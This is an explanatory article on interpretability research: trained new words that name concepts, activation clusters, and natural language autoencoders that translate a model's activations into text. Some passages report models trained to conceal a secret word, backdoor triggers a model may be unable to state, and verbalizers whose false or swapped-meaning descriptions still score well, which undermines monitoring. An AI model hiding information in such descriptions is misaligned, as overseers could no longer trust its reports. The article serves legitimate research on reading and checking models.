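To get longer descriptions, they asked Gemma 12 questions about each word and had Gemini 2.5 Flash condense the replies into one instruction. These instructions closed 83 per cent of the gap on average, slightly less than the 92 per cent for the words themselves.

Gemini may have inferred some of the meanings from the style of Gemma's replies rather than from the descriptions in them. Each question also contained the request used in training, so Gemma's replies often displayed the behaviour they were supposed to describe. For the word that meant using "like", Gemma wrongly said that it meant focusing on a single element, but filled many of its replies with "like". Gemini's instruction then recommended "like" as a filler, and Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini based this on the style of the replies. They could test this by giving Gemini ordinary answers written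 with the new word, with no questions about its meaning, and checking whether it writes an equally good instruction.

An instruction can also pass the test without describing the intended concept. The stronger model's instructions for the wrong-answer examples specified factual errors and other serious flaws, but the instruction drawn from Gemma's replies specified a randomly selected word or a random string of characters. It closed 127 per cent of the gap, presumably because the judge gave nonsense a high score for wrongness. Anyone using it to identify wrong answers would miss fluent, plausible mistakes. Laina and colleagues' describability test would have exposed this problem.

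Single-word synonyms did much worse, and many seem to describe the embedding's starting point. The word for using "like" started as a copy of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "alone" and "single". The word for short answers started as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate".

Larger models aren't reliably better at explaining new words. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) trained words for harmful behaviours as part of a method to prevent users from accessing those behaviours. They asked three models with 27 to 32 billion weights what the word for reckless sports advice meant, 90 times each. Qwen's most common answer was "imbalance", though it sometimes said "risky" or "careless". Gemma's top answers were "understand", "lied" and "succeed". OLMo mostly answered "entity" and "object". The new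 word had started as a copy of "thing", and OLMo mostly gave the same two answers for an untrained copy.

Yet the same models correctly judged, at least 93 per cent of the time, whether the word applied to a held-out answer or which of two such answers it fitted better. A model, like a person, can therefore recognise members of a category without being able to describe it.

Africa and Holmes had trained their words on questions of this kind. In a pilot study with two smaller Qwen models, words trained only through requests, as in the 2025 study, fell short on such questions in 11 of 12 tests. So a word that works in requests may be a poor name for a concept. Hewitt and colleagues also did not let the model write the new words itself, so it could only read them.

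### A synonym that may work only for models

In an informal experiment, Hewitt and colleagues prompted Gemma for ten synonyms of a new word that had been trained to produce one-sentence answers. Gemma's output described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and included "lack" in the list. Adding "Give me a lack answer" to questions cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4, although that model had never received the trained word. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that people would see as unrelated to the original but that has a similar effect on the model.

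"Give me a record answer" left the number of sentences unchanged, so an odd request alone doesn't explain the effect. But nobody tested whether the synonym works only on machines. People asked for a "lack answer" might also guess that something should be missing and write less. The synonym worked on two Google models, which is weak evidence about models from other companies.

If people can't make sense of "lack", it is a usable name only for the model. That would matter for the many studies in which one language model labels a cluster or feature and another checks the label. Both models might respond to a word in a way that people don't, so a label could score well even if a person couldn't use it to work out what belongs in the group. Researchers would have to test the labels with people to find this out.

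Mistral also made up words. When Park and colleagues asked about their word for child-friendly answers, it produced "Poornessily", which it defined as making things simple and easy to understand. They suggest this was a failed attempt to write the new word. They don't report putting "Poornessily" into a prompt, so it may have no effect on the model's answers.

### Labelling or discovering

A new word can show how a model interpreted a set of examples, as Gemma's description of wrong answers did. But if a researcher had to know the concept to collect the examples, the word can't reveal a concept that nobody suspected.

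In the position paper, Hewitt and colleagues came closer to discovery by having a model sort the examples. They had Gemma write several answers to each question and score them, then trained a word to favour its highest-scoring answers over its lowest. When asked for an "extremely good" answer, with the new word in place of "good", Gemma wrote effusively. When asked for an "extremely not good" one, it sometimes refused, and refusals had often received its lowest scores. The average scores were 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, a small difference. The researchers still chose to score quality, so they had a name for the concept before they started. They suggest that methods for discovering concepts, such as the one used on AlphaZero, could be a basis for new words.

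### Could an unnamed cluster supply the examples?

Clustering can group examples without anyone choosing a concept first, so the members of an unnamed cluster could be used to train a new word. Research from 2026 has worked on the two halves of this idea separately. Specht and colleagues found clusters without using labels, then had a language model name them in existing words. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) doesn't need names, because a cluster's members define the concept. It discards clusters with fewer than eight members and keeps the rest only if their members agree more closely than a random group of the same size.

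*Concept Tokens* (2026) describes training a new token on text about a concept, for example by replacing "Eiffel Tower" with the token throughout the Wikipedia article. This can't work for an unnamed cluster, because nobody has written about it. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) proposes new tokens for skills that a model could combine without any change to its weights.

To train a new word for a cluster, a researcher would have to adapt the training examples, because members of a cluster are usually single tokens in context and the 2025 method needs whole answers. Africa and Holmes' questions would fit better. The researcher could show the model a snippet with one token marked, ask whether the new word applies to that token, and train the word so that the model answers "yes" for members and "no" for tokens from the nearest other cluster. The two unexplained halves of the verb cluster in Qwen2.5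 would make a good first case.

A researcher could test the new word by checking whether it picks out members of the cluster that were left out of training. An embedding has thousands of adjustable numbers and might memorise its examples, so the researcher should also train words on random groups of tokens. If the cluster's word did much better than the words for random groups, the cluster would be coherent to the model, even if people could not see what its members had in common.

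The researcher could then ask the model what the word means and check whether people can use the answer to sort new snippets. If they can't, the model could still use the word to write new text, and the researcher could check whether that text's activation vectors fall in the cluster. If they do, people could learn from these new examples, much as the grandmasters learned from puzzles.

A failure would be harder to interpret, because a model may use a grouping in its middle layers without being able to answer questions about it. The cluster could be real even if no trained word picked out its members.

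## Translating activations into sentences

A cluster's label has to fit all its members, so it leaves out whatever is particular to one of them. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced a method that writes a separate paragraph about each activation vector instead of grouping the vectors. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report that these paragraphs tend to be right about the theme of a text but are often wrong about its details. When a model solves a maths problem without writing out any steps, the paragraphs sometimes describe a plausible method, but it is hard to tell whether the model used it.

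### Into text and back

Like a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder compresses a vector and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is English text. It consists of two language models, both copied from the target model (the one researchers want to understand). The verbalizer receives an activation vector in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of it. The reconstructor produces a vector from the description without receiving the original, so all its information about the original comes from the text.

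Training reduces the average squared distance between the original vector h and the rebuilt one:

loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

V(h) is the verbalizer's description of h, and R turns a description back into a vector. All vectors are first scaled to length 1.

A verbalizer copied from the target model wrote nonsense, because it had never received a middle-layer vector as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained the verbalizer and the reconstructor on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They cut texts off at random points and had Claude list the four or five features that a language model would most likely use to predict what came next. The last feature had to describe the very end of the text. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the vectors, and the reconstructor to produce the vectors from the summaries. Claude received only the text, so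 its summaries were guesses about what the vectors contained.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the verbalizer writes its own descriptions without using the summaries. Training makes descriptions that lead to better reconstructions more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to rebuild vectors from the verbalizer's current descriptions. A penalty discourages large changes from the way the verbalizer wrote after the warm start.

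### What the score leaves out

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average squared distance of the vectors from their mean)

Always guessing the mean scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Suppose the only two vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and each vector's squared distance from it is 0.5. If the reconstructor returns (0.96, 0.28) and (0.28, 0.96), each squared error is 0.08, and the score is 1 − 0.08/0.5 = 0.84.

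The warm start typically gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, the reconstruction still misses 30 per cent of the variation. Some of the missing detail may not have fit into the description, or the reconstructor may not have learned to use it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest that some information may be "unverbalizable", meaning the model can't put it into words. Their example is a model with a backdoor, which behaves differently when the input contains a secret trigger. The model may be unable to state the trigger even though other tools can detect it.

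The missing 30 per cent could include the property that members of an unnamed cluster share. As with sparse autoencoders, the missing part may strongly affect the model's output.

The information that the text does recover may be rather mundane. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) cite earlier work in which removing the last paragraph of a description, which was about the final token, ruined the reconstruction, while removing the other two paragraphs hardly mattered. An autoencoder they trained using only the last paragraph of each of Claude's summaries scored 0.67, compared with 0.70 for the full version. This resembles Rumbelow's explanation of why so many clusters look like words, which is that the largest part of a vector often reflects the current token.

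### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

The loss does not require the text to be true, or even readable. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers eventually produced garbled text while their scores rose.

Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score can show that a reader will understand the descriptions correctly. Suppose the verbalizer swapped the words "dog" and "cat", and the reconstructor swapped them back. The score would be the same, but every description of a cat or dog would mislead a person. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue similarly in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, though without the mathematics, that a sentence can contain enough information to identify a vector and still describe it wrongly.

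Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions for hidden codes by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the choice or order of words probably doesn't hide much information. The tests don't rule out swapped meanings, because if "cat" stood for a dog in English, "chat" would still stand for a dog in French.

Zhang and Turner showed that false descriptions can work almost as well as ordinary ones. They trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B. One had the usual warm start. For the other, they told Claude to write summaries in which every statement was false.

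| | Usual warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Score after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Score after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims judged true after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims judged true after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning nearly closed the gap in reconstruction but not in truthfulness, and it made the ordinary verbalizer less truthful. But even in the false summaries, Claude nearly always quoted the final word correctly, and its false claims often kept to the general subject, which may be enough for the reconstructor. The model and training set were small, and even the ordinary verbalizer's claims were mostly false, so a better verbalizer might depend more on the truth.

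Training removes text that carries no information. When Zhang and Turner added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, the sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. It took up space and, because it was the same for every vector, couldn't help distinguish them. A false statement that varies with the vector can help, and the loss doesn't penalize it for being false.

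### Right theme, wrong detail

Anthropic's verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 was much more accurate. According to Zhang and Turner, 64 per cent of its claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28 per cent of claims about people, places and other entities and 24 per cent of claims about details. Yet its reconstruction score was 0.61, lower than the 0.70 of the small verbalizer whose claims were nearly all false. The two tests used different models and judges, but the comparison is a reason not to use the score to rank verbalizers by truthfulness.

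The descriptions sometimes include details that are not in the text. One description of a text about Korean historical records correctly identified the subject but named a source that the text never mentioned. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the description of a poem about a rabbit included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. A claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also tends to make the reconstruction worse than deleting a false one does, but the difference is too noisy to check single claims. These findings cover only claims about the text, which anyone can check, so claims about the model's reasoning could be more or less reliable.

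Denamganaï tested how much a reader can learn from such descriptions. For each of 96 conversations, a program wrote a true account and several altered versions with one or two claims changed. Other programs then ranked the accounts using only the verbalizer's description of a vector from the conversation. A score of 0 per cent meant that a program did no better than it would with a description from the wrong conversation, and 100 per cent meant a perfect ranking. When the true account was ranked against accounts of other conversations, most of the programs scored between 58 and 74 per cent. A language model ranking it against the altered versions scored only 12 per cent, or about 25 per cent on a second target model. It scored at least 92 per cent when given the conversation itself.

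Participants in the study by Laina and colleagues had the same difficulty with image clusters that looked alike. People can tell one conversation from another by a description of its theme alone, but they need more detail to tell a true account from a slightly altered one.

### Editing a rhyme

One way to check a description is to change it and see what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the verbalizer's description contained "rabbit" several times.

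The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation vector at the line break. When the added vector was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded about half the time. Some of the other endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the original activation vector with the one rebuilt from the edited text didn't change Opus's rhyme, but it did work on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku at a different layer.

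The experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn words into a change that the model responds to. The experiment is weaker evidence that the original description was right, because the edited text contained "mouse" and may have made that word more likely everywhere. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognised this and tried an edit that didn't contain the answer. They asked Opus for a random odd number in a prompt that also included a formula rewarding even ones, and Opus nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did. This is better evidence that the description was right, although the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and didn't seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public service.

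Another case comes closer to hidden arithmetic. Opus had to solve a sum whose answer was 491, using a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. It reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before it used the tool. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each sparse feature affects an output, supported this by showing that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model was still reading the problem. The two methods together are more convincing than either alone, but this is a single, selected example, and the evidence concerns the result of the calculation rather than its steps.

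### Maths problems without written steps

A 2026 study posted on an online forum looked for the steps of the models' reasoning. It used the verbalizers Anthropic had released for three openly available models, Qwen2.5 (7B), Gemma 3 (27B) and Llama 3.3 (70B). The study gave the models about 600 problems from American middle-school competitions and 300 from Hungarian high-school ones. The models had to answer immediately, so any reasoning had to take place in their activations. To help them, the prompt included ten solved examples and stated each problem five times.

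The verbalizer received one vector, taken at the last position before the answer, from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. It did not receive the problem or the answer. Five runs of Claude Opus 4.7 then graded whether the verbalizer's description contained the model's answer, a plausible method, intermediate values and a coherent line of reasoning.

Gemma answered only 15 per cent of the problems correctly and Llama 18 per cent, so the researchers concentrated on the 123 easiest. Each model got 45 of these right and 78 wrong. The table gives the percentage of descriptions in each group.

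| The description contained | Gemma, right answers | Llama, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, possibly among others | 84 | 78 | 47 | 38 |
| The model's answer, clearly singled out | 42 | 44 | 0 | 10 |
| At least a hint of reasoning that could lead to it | 76 | 60 | 14 | 21 |
| Something like a chain of thought | 16 | 16 | 1 | 0 |

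The results for Qwen were much worse. The researchers said these verbalizers can "possibly, but definitely not reliably" reveal a model's hidden reasoning.

The best descriptions are impressively specific. One problem was to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). The description contained the formula for a slope, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2, although it also listed irrelevant numbers such as 1.5. Another problem was to count the three-digit numbers whose digits are different primes in increasing order. The correct answer is 4, the number of ways to choose three of the four one-digit primes. Gemma answered 10, and the description referred to choosing three from five, which gives 10.

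### Reading a method or inventing one

A verbalizer can do some maths itself, since it started as a copy of the target model. If it can recover the problem and the answer from the vector, it could fill in a method that the target never used. The table fits this explanation, because it is easier to invent a sensible method for reaching a right answer than a wrong one. The table also fits the simpler explanation that the models did more real reasoning on problems they could solve.

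To test how good an invented description could be, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 imitate the verbalizer's descriptions from the problem and, sometimes, the model's output. The best of ten imitations led to a reconstruction as good as the one from the verbalizer's description, though a single imitation usually didn't. So the reconstruction score can't show that the verbalizer reports anything beyond the problem and a guess at the answer.

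Editing the descriptions didn't settle the matter either. One problem asked for the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. The answer is 6, but Gemma gave 561, the smallest of the Carmichael numbers, which resemble primes in some tests. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, and editing out this apparent mistake changed Gemma's answer to 6. But when the researchers tried similar edits on 65 problems, Gemma's answer became correct in 11 with the problem's own edit and in 10 with an edit from a random other problem. Disturbing the vector seems to have helped as much as correcting the supposed mistake.

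The risk is clearer with a related tool, which was trained to answer questions about activation vectors. Given the vectors for a problem's text, it wrote convincing solutions that reached the right answer just as often when the target model had got the problem badly wrong, so it was evidently solving the problem itself.

Verbalizers get some information from the vector. *Models are blind outside the J-space, NLAs aren't* describes adding a concept's vector to the activations for a neutral text. The verbalizer named the concept 46 per cent of the time when the concept made up a minor part of the resulting vector, and never when it was absent. But naming an added concept is much easier than reporting the steps of a calculation.

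### Too coarse for the numbers

Reconstruction was also too inaccurate to track the calculations. The researchers varied the price in a problem about how many cans of soup a dollar buys. For all three models, always guessing the average vector for these variants gave a smaller error than the autoencoder did. The autoencoder's score was therefore below zero, even though the same kind of autoencoder scores 0.6 to 0.8 on varied text.

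Both can be true, because the score depends on how much the vectors differ from each other. Suppose the average squared error is 0.3. If the vectors' average squared distance from their mean is 1, the score is 1 − 0.3/1 = 0.7. Variants of one problem might have an average squared distance of only 0.1 from their mean, and the same error gives 1 − 0.3/0.1 = −2. Gemma's descriptions still carried some information about the price, but Qwen's apparently carried none.

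The weak results have several possible causes. The verbalizer received a vector from only one layer, and steps may be visible in others. When the researchers ran Gemma's verbalizer on neighbouring layers for a question about the diagonals of an octagon, the formula first appeared at layer 38 and the answer at layer 39. Using only one position probably mattered less, because blocking most of the information from the positions between the problem and the answer had little effect on the model. More training might also help. It is also possible that the models do little hidden reasoning on these problems. The three models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones may do more.

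### Multiplying digit by digit

A separate experiment used simpler arithmetic. Qwen2.5 7B multiplied numbers, writing its answers one digit at a time. For 7 × 24 = 168, the description just before the "1" contained 9 × 12 = 108. The description before the "6" contained 2 × 8 = 16, and the one before the "8" contained 12 × 14 = 168. Each substitute product has the right digit in the right place. Over many problems, the substitute products had the right digit in the right place 90.5 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent when the experimenter shuffled the descriptions.

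The experimenter worried that the verbalizer was finishing the calculation itself, in which case its descriptions would not show how Qwen multiplies. A linear classifier could find the digit in the same vectors only 50.8 per cent of the time. When the experimenter changed the digit in the description and put the rebuilt vector into Qwen, Qwen produced the new digit in only about 5 per cent of cases.

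Qwen's mistakes help test whether the verbalizer reads the answer from Qwen's activations or calculates it itself. In 137 cases where Qwen wrote a wrong digit, the description indicated the same wrong digit 88 times and the right one only once. A verbalizer that was calculating the correct product would usually have indicated the right digit. But the verbalizer is a copy of Qwen, so it might calculate the product and make the same mistakes. A verbalizer built from a model that makes different mistakes would help distinguish these explanations.

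An Anthropic interpretability researcher replied with another experiment that swapped vectors between multiplication problems. The swap hardly affected the answer at layer 20, where the verbalizer reads, but fully determined it by layer 24. Qwen's digit was apparently not yet determined at layer 20, which strengthens the suspicion that the verbalizer did part of the calculation. It also explains why editing the description had so little effect, so that test's failure is less damaging than it seemed.

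### More layers and more training

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested some of these explanations on Qwen3-8B. Mossing also co-authored the original paper. In their version of the maths test, Qwen answered 4,913 competition problems immediately, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether any of five descriptions mentioned a technique that could have produced the answer. This standard is lenient because a verbalizer that recovered the problem could name a suitable technique even if Qwen had not used it.

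The maths score rose during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning, then fell over the next 400 while reconstruction kept improving, so more of the same training isn't the remedy. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the method of calculation contributes little to the reconstruction, and that more useful information gradually replaces it in the description. Copying out the original text, for example, would give a good reconstruction but reveal nothing about the model's reasoning.

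They also gave the verbalizer vectors from 28 layers and a summary of the vectors at earlier positions. Near the end of training, they added a reward for true claims. Results improved on most of their tests. They list two exceptions, and the maths test isn't one of them. Rewarding truth throughout training had worked less well because the descriptions became vague. For a text about a Korean-language programme, one description began "Academic event or presentation announcement". A vague claim is more likely to be true but less useful for telling one vector from another.

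One of the exceptions was a test of whether a misleading hint had caused a model's wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the vectors may not contain this information at all. But in a similar test on two other models, Denamganaï found that a linear classifier could partly recover the information from the vectors, even though the verbalizer's descriptions never mentioned the hint.

Verbalizers do better when a hidden step is a single familiar word. Denamganaï describes WorkspaceBench, which asks a model to complete sentences such as "The chemical symbol for the element with atomic number 26 is". To answer "Fe", the model presumably has to identify iron first. Verbalizers revealed many of these intermediate words, but nearly every description also contained a claim that the surrounding text contradicted. A reader could often guess the word from the prompt, so its presence in a description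 doesn't prove that it came from the vector.

### Describing a cluster

A verbalizer could also describe a whole cluster if it received the centroid, which is the average of the members' vectors, instead of one member's vector. Bazzani and Mossing tried something similar by averaging the vectors of neighbouring tokens. Averaging preserved information that was present at every position and weakened information from a single position. The same effect in a centroid would help with naming a cluster, since a name should describe what the members share.

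For two clusters that look alike, the difference between their centroids may be more informative. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and had a verbalizer describe the result. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models. The same method might show what separates the two halves of Qwen's verb cluster.

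The description would need the same checks as any other label, including a comparison with random groups and a describability test against the nearest other cluster. If people failed that test, the cluster might still have a name that the verbalizer did not produce. The warm start trained the verbalizer to describe vectors in the terms Claude uses to summarise a text, and reinforcement learning rewards a new way of describing them only if it improves the reconstruction.
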